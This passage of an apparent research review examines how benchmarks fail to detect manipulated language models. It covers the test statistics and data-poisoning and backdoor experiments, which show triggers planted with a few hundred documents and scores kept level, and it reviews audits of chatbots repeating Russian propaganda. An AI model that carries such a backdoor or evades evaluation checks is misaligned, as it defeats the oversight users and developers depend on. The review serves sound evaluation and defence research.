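How often a test draws out harmful answers depends on the prompts and the scoring as well as on the model. Kaur therefore generalizes the formula by replacing *p* with *q*₁, the probability that one test run finds harm in a dangerous model, and *rp* with *q*₀, the same probability for an acceptable model. Each clean run then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀).

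If an expert's attack works on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed attack divides the odds by nine. A benchmark on which the dangerous model gives harmful answers to 1 prompt in 1,000 would need about 4,400 clean answers to match that. But if the attack also works on 85% of acceptable models, five failed attacks in a row are worth less than that one. If it works equally often on both, its failure is no evidence at all. (Kaur chose these rates as illustrations and didn't measure them for any real attack.)

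Reports of such tests usually give only the attack's success rate on the tested model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that success rates often don't show which of two systems is safer, because testers measured different things or measured them badly. Kaur makes the related point that interpreting a failed attack requires knowing how often it works on a model known to be dangerous. Companies almost never report that rate.

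In the earlier medicine example, the manipulated chatbot plays down the side effects in 30% of conversations about the medicine, and the unmanipulated one in 2%. The manipulated chatbot has a 2.8% chance of giving ten clean answers in a row, and the unmanipulated one has an 82% chance, so ten clean answers divide the odds of manipulation by about 29. If the tester used random conversations instead, only 1 in 10,000 would concern the medicine, and the same evidence would take about 120,000 clean answers. This is roughly 1/*w* times as many, where *w* is the target share. An average score requires far more, on the order of 1/*w*², but a tester who knows what to ask about needs only ten questions.

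When an expert adapts each prompt to the model's last answer, a hundred prompts count as a single attempt, because each depends on the ones before it. For a second attempt, someone, preferably a different person, has to start again from the beginning. Kaur thinks counting every prompt separately is the most likely way for testers to overstate their evidence.

### Near-duplicates and repeated answers

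The rule of three also assumes that the prompts are independent. If AdvBench's 520 prompts were 52 requests in ten wordings each, and a model always reacted the same way to all ten wordings, the test would amount to 52 independent trials. The upper limit would then be 5.6% instead of 0.57%.

Real near-duplicates are less alike than that. The correction for variants of mathematics problems also applies here. It gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would provide as much information. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 within groups of 25 prompts reduces the effective size of a 520-prompt test to about 153. Kaur adds that the effective size is only a rough guide to the limit on a rare harm's rate, and that testers should use a statistical model that accounts for the groups directly.

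The loss varies a good deal in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, put 120 prompts to four models five times each. The resulting 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent answers.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models with neighbouring ranks on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with questions in 14 subjects. Grouping the questions by subject typically reduced the effective sample size by a factor of 1.88. For one pair of models, the factor was 31.5 because most of the gap between them came from particular subjects. That pair is the most relevant here because a targeted manipulation would also produce a difference concentrated in one subject.

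Asking a model the same thing repeatedly adds even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same item ten times, and the ten ratings gave as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones. A few repetitions are still worthwhile, because a single answer can mislead. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of 20 answers to the same prompt only 92.5% of the time.

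Published results don't always make clear what the testers counted. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response from its model Claude 2 that was more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculated from this that the rate per prompt is between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't say how many were harmful. Users receive responses, so the rate per response matters more to them, but nobody outside the company can calculate it. In a preliminary review of nine such reports from AI companies, Kaur found only one harm rate with both exact counts, and no information about how similar the responses were.

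### The gap between test prompts and real use

A clean result puts an upper bound on the harm rate only for prompts like those in the test. Suppose a tester draws 2,000 prompts at random from a chatbot's real conversations, where 1 in 10,000 prompts involves the target of a manipulation. The chance that the test contains no such prompt is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or 82%, so a chatbot that misbehaves every time the target comes up would still pass at least that often.

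The rule of three leads to the same conclusion. A clean result on 2,000 random prompts puts the upper limit on the rate of manipulation across all conversations at 0.15%, which is 15 times the target's share of conversations, *w*. The rate within the target, *m*, could therefore be as high as 100%. A clean result on *n* random prompts limits *m* to about 3/(*nw*), so the test needs more than 30,000 prompts to bring the limit below 100%, and 300,000 to bring it down to 10%. About 30 clean answers to questions within the target would also bring it down to 10%.

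Most safety tests don't use a random sample of real conversations. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The difference is partly by design, because the benchmark prompts are written to imitate people who want something harmful, while the queries came mostly from ordinary users. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

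*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes weighting each category of harm by how common it is in real conversations, since a 1% failure rate affects far more people in a common category than in a rare one. This gives a better estimate of the total harm users will encounter, but it would give very little weight to a manipulation aimed at one medicine or one person.

The gap is widest when something is rare in tests but common for some users. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow, and an owner who drives in snow on nearly every trip. Suppose 1 test trip in 10,000 is snowy and the car drives perfectly on all the others. In snow it either always fails or never does, and the testers don't know which. By Srivastava's formula, any estimate of this owner's risk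 from 1,000 random test trips will be wrong by at least 23 percentage points on average for one of the two possible cars.

Testers can deliberately look for snow. But Srivastava shows that, in the worst case, choosing each new prompt based on earlier answers doesn't help. If the trigger is effectively random, every prompt has the same small chance of containing it. Testers who suspect a particular topic can do better, but the worst case may be close to the truth when the trigger is an arbitrary password. Test results can also differ from ordinary use because a model detects the test and behaves better during it.

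Real use also gives a model many more chances than a test does. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. Testers start an AI agent ten times at each step, and it fails all 40 times. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, testers can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the test, and the test cannot check that assumption.

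## Experiments in which models were manipulated and benchmark scores were checked

The calculations so far assume that somebody can change how a model handles one subject without changing anything else. Several research groups have manipulated models and then run ordinary benchmarks on them. The scores mostly stayed the same, although a few of these comparisons are weaker than they look.

### False medical claims

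Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced a small part of The Pile, a popular collection of training text, with medical misinformation and trained language models on the result. They also trained models on the unaltered text, so they could compare the manipulated models with clean versions, which outsiders don't have.

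The first poisoned models had 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and 0.5% or 1% of their training text was false. The researchers then lowered that share, and the smallest that still made a significant difference was 0.001% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words), in a model with 4 billion parameters. In that experiment, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with false claims about vaccines, and harmful content increased by 4.8%, according to their account quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

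According to Alber and colleagues' supplement, people judged the results by reading hundreds of passages. The models continued prompts such as "side effects of" followed by the name of a vaccine. They didn't answer questions because they weren't chatbots. Every prompt was about a medical topic under test, so no unrelated prompts diluted the effect.

Even so, the effect at the lowest dose is small and uncertain. Carew, a physician who summarized the study, gives a P-value of 0.038, which means that chance would produce a difference at least this large in about 4% of such comparisons. If the 4.8% effect is a difference in percentage points and the test was two-sided, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 9.3 points. If the test was one-sided, like the researchers' tests of possible remedies, the two-sided 95% interval includes zero.

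The poisoned models matched the clean ones on the usual benchmarks, so somebody who checked them only with these benchmarks would have found nothing wrong. Five of the benchmarks were medical, with 6,493 questions in total, but the models' medical knowledge could still have been damaged. MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams, has 1,273 test questions, enough to reliably detect a gap of about 5 points between two models but not a much smaller one. Models this small also probably score little better than guessing on such exams, so damage to their knowledge could lower their scores only slightly.

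TechSpot reports that at the higher doses, the models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects the misinformation hadn't targeted. Shortly before this study appeared, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, had planted false medical facts more directly, by altering 1.1% of a model's parameters. The model maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks.

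### Checking answers against known facts

Alber and colleagues did find a check that caught most of the harmful passages. It uses a knowledge graph, a database of facts that link two things, such as a drug and a disease it may treat. Another language model, GPT-4, breaks each passage into statements of this form. A program then looks up each statement in a graph of 416,302 medical facts and treats any it can't find as false.

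This check caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Its overall accuracy was 78.1%. Together, these figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. Its flags would be less reliable in routine use if harmful passages were rarer. If only 5% of passages were harmful, only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

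Unlike the benchmarks, the check examined what the models wrote about the affected topics, so it detected the manipulation. The check relies on a list of accepted facts, which exists for much of medicine but not for opinions about a politician.

The researchers also tried three common remedies. They told the model to keep to the best medical evidence, gave it relevant research abstracts, and further trained a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful content. The first two might work better on a commercial chatbot, since these models were not trained to follow instructions.

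### Backdoors and their clean twins

Backdoors should be even harder to detect with benchmarks, because the trigger doesn't appear in the questions. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, using Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger, then compared it with the original model on eight benchmarks.

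The backdoor lowered the average score by 0.04 points. The largest change was on the reasoning test LogiQA, where the score fell from 23.0% to 22.0%. When the researchers reran LogiQA on the original model, their score was 1.5 points above the published one, a larger difference than the backdoor caused.

This result is weakened because the benchmarks tested a model whose backdoor had already faded somewhat. The model was trained for five steps on poisoned data and then 995 on clean data before the benchmarks, and Souly and colleagues found that clean training gradually weakens the backdoor.

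Their second comparison used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that normally refuses harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Of the 1,000 examples, 100 taught it to comply when a trigger was present. It then complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those that didn't. The researchers also fine-tuned a clean twin on 1,000 harmless examples, and gave all three models 100 questions from each of three benchmarks:

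| Benchmark | Original model | Clean twin | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76% | 58% | 69% |

The backdoored model scored far below the original, but its clean twin fell further, so the drop came from fine-tuning in general. A tester who compared only the backdoored model with the original might have suspected tampering. Souly and colleagues think scores fell partly because neither training set contained multiple-choice questions, so both models got worse at answering with a letter. They suggest that the backdoored model kept more of its abilities because its training data were more varied.

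This is a counterexample to the premise that a manipulated model performs worse than it would have without the manipulation. The tests were small, but the 25-point gap on ARC-Easy is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of questions.

### Prejudice from harmless-looking text

In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied AI-written text, which companies increasingly use to train models. They fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on material such as short stories. The models became prejudiced against a social group even though filters had removed every text that mentioned it.

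The researchers measured bias with BBQ, a benchmark that includes questions such as which of two people committed a crime, without giving enough information to tell. The right answer to these questions is "unknown". The bias score, which ranges from −100 to 100, multiplies a model's lean towards the stereotype by the share of questions it gets wrong. Llama's score for Muslims rose by 31.7 points, while its average for other religions fell by 3.0.

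The prejudice also appeared when the models answered in their own words. Another model, GPT-4o, rated each answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted ratings of 50 or more as biased. The share of biased answers rose from 20.4% to 46.8% for religion, from 20.4% to 70.0% for race, and from 18.8% to 80.4% for poverty. About a fifth of the original model's answers already counted as biased, so either that model was fairly prejudiced or GPT-4o's ratings were strict, but the increases are large in either case.

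Cho and colleagues report that general abilities barely changed, with scores on science, mathematics and programming tests typically shifting by no more than 0.1 percentage points. If so, general benchmarks would not have revealed the prejudice. BBQ revealed it easily because it was written to measure that kind of bias.

However, those general scores are hard to interpret. Mistral, one of the three models, reportedly lost 0.03 points on the mathematics test GSM8K. That test has 1,319 questions, so each answer is worth about 0.08 points, and a single model's score can't fall by only 0.03. The figures could be averages over several fine-tuned models. They could also be fractions that the paper mislabels as percentage points, in which case Llama lost 12 points on the science test and 9 on the mathematics test, which are large enough drops to show up in benchmark scores.

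Even a 12-point loss wouldn't show that the prejudice caused it, because the researchers compared the general scores with those of the original models, not with copies fine-tuned on neutral stories. Llama's results in the backdoor experiment show how much ordinary fine-tuning can lower a score. The researchers also measured the general scores after three passes through the training data but judged the free answers after six. Until somebody settles the question of units, this study is good evidence that harmless-looking text can plant a narrow prejudice, but doubtful evidence that scores stay level when that happens.

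The researchers also tried to detect the manipulation before training. They wrote a suspected prejudice as a sentence and checked whether it made the texts in a dataset more probable than neutral sentences of the same form did. This method flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It caught all six datasets that targeted Muslims but only one of six that favoured men as leaders. With only 12 neutral datasets tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22% (95% confidence limit). A tester also has to know which prejudice to look for.

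### Tampering with the training itself

An attacker who runs the training can manipulate a model without planting any data. Su and colleagues, who proposed checking a training run by replaying parts of it, also tested an attack by a dishonest training company. The company knows how the check works and nudges the training calculations towards the answers it wants, keeping each nudge small enough to pass the check.

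This attack could change the targeted predictions while leaving overall benchmark performance nearly unchanged. The researchers' own check stopped it in every setting they tried, while each of three earlier checks failed to stop it in at least one setting.

The main comparisons are:

| Experiment | Size of the manipulation | Effect in the target | General scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alber and colleagues, 4-billion-parameter model | 0.001% of training tokens | Harmful content up 4.8% | Level with clean models |
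| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | 5 poisoned training steps out of about 143,000 | Switches to German after the trigger | Down 0.04 points on average |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama | 100 of 1,000 fine-tuning examples | Complies with 96% of harmful requests that contain the trigger | 7 to 30 points below the original model, 11 to 25 above the clean twin |
| Cho and colleagues, Llama | About 3,700 texts | Biased answers up 26 to 62 points | Down 0.04 to 0.12 points as reported, possibly 4 to 12 |
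| Su and colleagues | Small changes to training calculations | Chosen predictions changed | Nearly unchanged |

Wu, Hong and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) that a manipulation can also be tied to a benchmark, so that the score rises with the manipulation.

### How much poisoned data it takes

Training sets keep growing, which makes manipulation harder if an attacker has to control a fixed share of the data, but easier if a fixed number of documents is enough, because there are more places to plant them.

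Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and tried to plant a backdoor that would make the models write gibberish after a trigger. Larger models usually train on more text, and here the largest had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

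In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to be fond of a particular person, country or religion, with no trigger. They measured this by asking 50 variants of "Name your favourite" and counting how often the model named the target. With Catholicism as the target, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. The poisoned share was 40% in both sets.

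The trigger is a better explanation for the disagreement than the stage of training. Clean text hardly ever contains an attacker's chosen phrase, so it doesn't teach the model a different response to that phrase. A general fondness for Catholicism doesn't depend on a trigger, so every clean example counteracts it by teaching the model to answer in the ordinary way. The stage of training probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered most in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

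If this is right, the effect of poisoned data depends on how much clean data deals with the same inputs. Almost no clean data contains a secret phrase, but some covers any single topic. That amount may be small enough to explain why Alber and colleagues needed so little misinformation without a trigger. One million tokens is a tiny share of 100 billion, but a much larger share of the training text about vaccines. No experiment here tests this explanation directly.

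Clean data can strengthen a manipulation. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever the name Michael appeared, but it never did. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind of task, it answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared and never otherwise. Extra training on the poisoned examples alone didn't have this effect.

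Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the trigger always appears together with the same kind of task, so training can link the German either to the name or to the task, and it mostly links it to the task. The clean examples contain the task without the name or the German, which leaves the name as the better predictor. The share of the planted behaviour that carries over to ordinary conversations with the trigger is then

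*L* = 1 / [1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qN*)],

where *P* is the number of poisoned examples, *N* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* set how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76, but adding any number of unrelated ones (*q* = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

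Under the formula, *L* can't exceed 1/(1 + *c*/*P*) however many clean examples there are, so a minimum of poisoned data is still necessary. In the experiment with German, the minimum was about 500 examples. The formula doesn't cover every case, since another small model learned the behaviour from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

The effect also appeared in other settings, but was sometimes weaker. With clean data, a model trained on obsolete bird names wrote like someone from the 19th century in 71.9% of its answers after the trigger, up from 8.1%. In an experiment on harmful behaviour, the share of misaligned answers rose only from 6.7% to 15.7%, compared with 4.3% for the original model.

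Companies that test each dataset separately before combining them could miss a poisoned one, because it could have no effect on its own but produce a backdoor in the full mixture. The clean data would also confine the behaviour to inputs containing the trigger, which benchmarks don't include.

### Targets that resist

Some manipulations have little effect. When Cho and colleagues tried to plant the reverse of common stereotypes, such as the idea that poor people are hard-working, the share of answers judged biased in that direction rose by only 2.4 to 4.6 points, compared with 26 to 62 points when they planted the stereotypes themselves. They suggest that fine-tuning mainly strengthens associations a model already has. A false claim that fits what people often write may be much easier to plant than one that doesn't.

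The effect also depends on the training text. Training on solutions to math problems never raised the bias score by more than 2.5 points, probably because a solution leaves little room for variation in style. Text from a different family of models also had less effect. Mistral's average bias score rose by 6.6 points instead of 19.3, and OLMo's fell slightly. An attacker who doesn't know which model will train on the text therefore can't count on the larger effects.

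Draganov and colleagues also found that the effect varied by model and by target. After training on pro-Reagan data, Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 96% of answers, but Gemma-4-12B did so in only 6%. For Catholicism, Gemma had the higher rate, at 38% compared with 12% for Qwen. Clean training gave 0% in every case, so even the 6% may be a real effect. However, the 50 test questions were rewordings of a single question, so they amount to far fewer than 50 independent tests.

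Later training can also weaken a backdoor. In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, further training on 100,000 clean examples reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the extensive later training that commercial models go through.

### Reading the success rates

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of targeted prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted. This rate, called the manipulated rate *m* here, is hard to interpret without the ordinary rate, *b*, for the original model. For example, a manipulated rate of 15.7% is nearly four times the original model's 4.3%, while the higher rate of 46.8% for religious bias is only about 2.3 times the original rate.

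Some of the published rates are also the highest reached at any point in training, including Cho and colleagues' main BBQ results and those from Clarke and colleagues' experiment on misaligned answers. An attacker can't usually choose when a company stops training, so the typical rate in practice would be somewhat lower.

The experiments also define success differently. Writing gibberish, switching to German and naming a favourite are easy to measure, but they are much simpler than what a serious attacker would want. None of these experiments planted a secret loyalty that guides a model through long and varied tasks. A more complicated behaviour might need more poisoned data, or might affect general performance enough to show up in benchmark scores.

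Most of the models were small by the standards of 2026. The largest that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters. But size may not protect a model. Draganov and colleagues' attack worked on OpenAI's much more capable GPT-4.1, and within the Gemma 3 family it worked better on larger models. They tried 11 ways of cleaning the data, and none reliably stopped the attack, though audits of the finished model sometimes revealed it.

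The published experiments are probably not a fair sample of all attempts. A team whose attack failed, or whose model did badly on every benchmark afterwards, would have less reason to write a paper. So although the experiments are good evidence that a manipulated model can keep its scores, they can't be used to estimate how often an attacker would succeed at this.

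## What has been measured in deployed chatbots

Outsiders who study a public chatbot usually don't know what somebody may have planted in it, and they have no clean version to compare it with. They can ask about a subject that somebody may have tried to manipulate and count the bad answers, but the count depends heavily on the questions and doesn't show why the answers are bad. Both problems arise in a dispute over the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites.

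### NewsGuard's 33%

The Pravda network consists of at least 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 (Shumlianskyi, 2025, *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda*), but one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. Several research groups therefore suspect that its operators want to reach AI models rather than people. They call this tactic LLM grooming, after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots.

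NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots in early 2025 and reported that they repeated false claims from a Moscow-based network 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*).

The test used 15 false claims, each worded in three ways (Walter and Muros, 2025, *Fact check*). A neutral prompt asked whether the claim was true, a leading prompt assumed that it was, and a malign prompt imitated a propagandist requesting a text that repeated it. Testing ten chatbots produced 450 answers. Shumlianskyi's percentages correspond to 151 answers that repeated the claim, 217 that refuted it and 82 that did neither.

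Malign prompts probably produced most of the 151 wrong answers. NewsGuard told Walter and Muros that neutral and leading prompts led to a wrong answer in about 16% of all cases. If this means 16% of the 300 answers to those prompts, malign prompts led to a wrong answer about 69% of the time. If it means 16% of all 450 answers, the rates were about 53% for malign prompts and 24% for the others.

In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends the malign prompts by pointing out that some people do use chatbots to write propaganda. That is a good reason to test such prompts. But propagandists are unlikely to make up a third of the people who ask about these claims, so the combined figure of 33% doesn't describe any real group of users.

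### A second test that found 5%

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim.

All 13 questions were yes-or-no questions, and none was leading. The wording differed most clearly on a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned it, and six of the ten chatbots repeated the story as fact, often citing Pravda articles. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and none of the 32 answers they received cited Pravda. Timing may also have contributed, since NewsGuard says that later tests tend to give different results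 because chatbots start to find articles that debunk the claim.

The choice of claims also affected the rate. Alyukov and colleagues took five questions from NewsGuard and based five on obscure details found only in Pravda stories. The other three were about famous claims that major news outlets had often debunked, such as the claim that American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine. No answer to those three cited Pravda.

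The choice of chatbots mattered about as much. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Without Gemini, the rate would have been 7 in 312, or about 2%. NewsGuard publishes only combined results, so outsiders can't recalculate its rate for the four chatbots that both teams tested.

NewsGuard scored chatbots more strictly than Alyukov and colleagues did, at least if its March test followed the rules of its regular audits. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, an answer counts as misinformation if it repeats a claim with only a caveat urging caution. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim. They left out 20 answers that cited Pravda but called the claim unverified or described conflicting reports. Counting all 20 would raise their rate from 5% to about 10%. NewsGuard's rule could raise it further, because some answers that didn't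 cite Pravda may have been just as cautious.

Neither test is as large as its number of answers suggests. In the second, all 34 answers that cited Pravda came from five of the 52 combinations of chatbot and question. Copilot cited Pravda in all eight of its answers to each of three questions. Replacing two or three questions could have changed the result considerably.

In NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), chatbots failed to counter Pravda claims 24% of the time, counting answers that avoided the question as failures. The comparable figure from March was 52%. The chatbots may have improved, or the later claims may have been easier to counter.

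### The missing comparison rates

The 33% and 5% figures both come from questions about false claims that the testers had picked. If the network has any effect, they are estimates of the manipulated rate, *m*. They are not rates for ordinary use, because neither team measured the target share, *w*, which is how often people ask about such claims. If, hypothetically, one conversation in 10,000 included such a question, NewsGuard's rate would mean that a false claim appeared in about one conversation in 30,000.

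Both tests also lack the ordinary rate, *b*, at which the chatbots would have repeated these claims if the Pravda network had never existed. NewsGuard's regular audits are a rough substitute. NewsGuard's *March 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) covered false claims from the news in general, and 11 chatbots repeated them 30.9% of the time. The rate for the Pravda claims was only 2.7 points higher. If that audit used the usual 30 prompts per chatbot, the standard error of the difference is at least 3.4 points, so chance could easily explain it.

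This comparison is imperfect because the claims differed and the Pravda network may also have spread some of the general ones. But it weakens the case that the network had infected chatbots, because they handled false news poorly in general and there is little sign that they did much worse on this network's claims.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover. A chatbot that searches for such a topic may find only propaganda. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations on many kinds of questions, but they found the citations almost only on obscure ones.

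That argument counts against the idea that 3.6 million articles have shifted chatbots' answers generally, but it is much weaker against a narrow effect, which would also show up on only a few questions. The two explanations are also compatible, since a propagandist can fill a data void on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely here, because the Pravda sites copy whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish and don't concentrate on neglected topics.

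### Search results and training data

Propaganda can reach a chatbot's answers through web search or training data. A chatbot with web search looks up pages while it prepares an answer and relies on what it finds. The company can block a bad site immediately without changing the underlying model. Propaganda in the training data may have changed the model itself, so its effect can persist after the site disappears and with search turned off. Removing that effect may require retraining.

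An auditor can separate the effects of training and search by turning search off, or by asking about events after the training data ends. Alyukov and colleagues left the chatbots on their normal settings, which let the chatbots decide whether to search. The results therefore describe what a user would have seen, but they can't show how much of it came from training. A link to a Pravda page suggests that the chatbot searched, although an answer can repeat a claim without linking to anything.

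Later audits mostly measured the search route, and their rates vary even more widely. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation. Demos, another think tank, tested claims from a Russian outlet under EU sanctions, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. The largest audit, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), covered Latvia's 2026 election.

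| Audit | Number of answers | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maristany de las Casas | 300 | Citing a source linked to the Russian state | 18% |
| Demos, as reported by InternetUA | 3,000 | Supporting or amplifying the outlet's claims | About 17% |
| GDI | 128 from each of two models | Repeating a false or contested claim, even with a caveat | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 | Citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 4.0% in Latvian, 9.8% in English, 34.6% in Russian |

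The highest rates come from GDI, which looked for the topics where chatbots were most likely to fail and counted a claim as repeated even if the chatbot added a warning. Mistral and Claude each repeated the claim in about 70% of their answers. Mistral presented it as true in 48% of those answers, or about 34% of all its answers, and Claude in 28%, or about 20% of all its answers. Answers to the same question also varied. Asked eight times whether Russia had captured the village of Volnoye, Mistral sometimes said yes without reservation and sometimes said there was no evidence of it.

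Prompt wording made a large difference in the ISD test. Neutral questions led to Russian state-linked sources 11% of the time, biased questions 18%, and questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view 24%. The ISD's main result could have been any of these figures with a different mix of prompts.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that the language of the question mattered most. An audit in Latvian alone would have missed most of the problem. Language had little effect in the ISD test, but that test used only English, Spanish, French, German and Italian.

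Data voids do not easily explain the Latvian results, because the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. These sources also did not become more common as the election approached, so the researchers blamed how chatbots select sources rather than a coordinated campaign. The answers were generally factual. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations, and the ISD found just two links to it. Openly Russian state media were a much larger source.

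Blocking known sites may not stop a chatbot from agreeing with their false claims. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to 1. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13, though the test was too small to rule out a benefit. Claims from these sites also circulate elsewhere, so a chatbot can find them on pages that aren't on the list.

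### What presence in training data shows

The Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use for training. In April 2026, the lab's *Pravda in the pipeline* reported that the archive held about 40,000 English-language pages from the Pravda network by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier.

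A monthly release of Common Crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, so 40,000 would be 0.002% of one release. They could still have an effect, since the network may supply a much larger share of the text on an obscure claim. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to teach models to respond to a trigger phrase, but this doesn't show that 40,000 pages are enough to change what models say about Ukraine, which is a different task.

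Before training a model on the archive, developers remove duplicates and filter out text they consider poor. To check whether propaganda had survived this process, DFRLab prompted Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, with the opening sentence of a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological weapons laboratories. The model reproduced the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023.

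The same method recovered nothing from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have learned from them without memorizing any article. The method can't test the Pravda network properly, because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the network's articles appeared.

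A model may be able to complete a propaganda article and still answer that its claims are false when asked, so even perfect recall wouldn't show that the model treats the article as true. DFRLab predicts that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models, but it didn't measure any effect on answers to ordinary questions. Measuring that effect would require comparing a model trained with the pages to one trained without them.

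The developers of a European language model did not wait for such evidence before removing Pravda domains and other propaganda from their Russian-language data (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026). They cite NewsGuard's figure of about a third as one reason. But filtering by domain would leave the original material in place, because the Pravda network copies its articles from other sources.

### State media and the tone of answers

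The evidence of an effect on training is better for state media than for the Pravda network. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies, including the experiment missing from the Pravda evidence.

They first searched CulturaX, a large public training dataset, for overlaps with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

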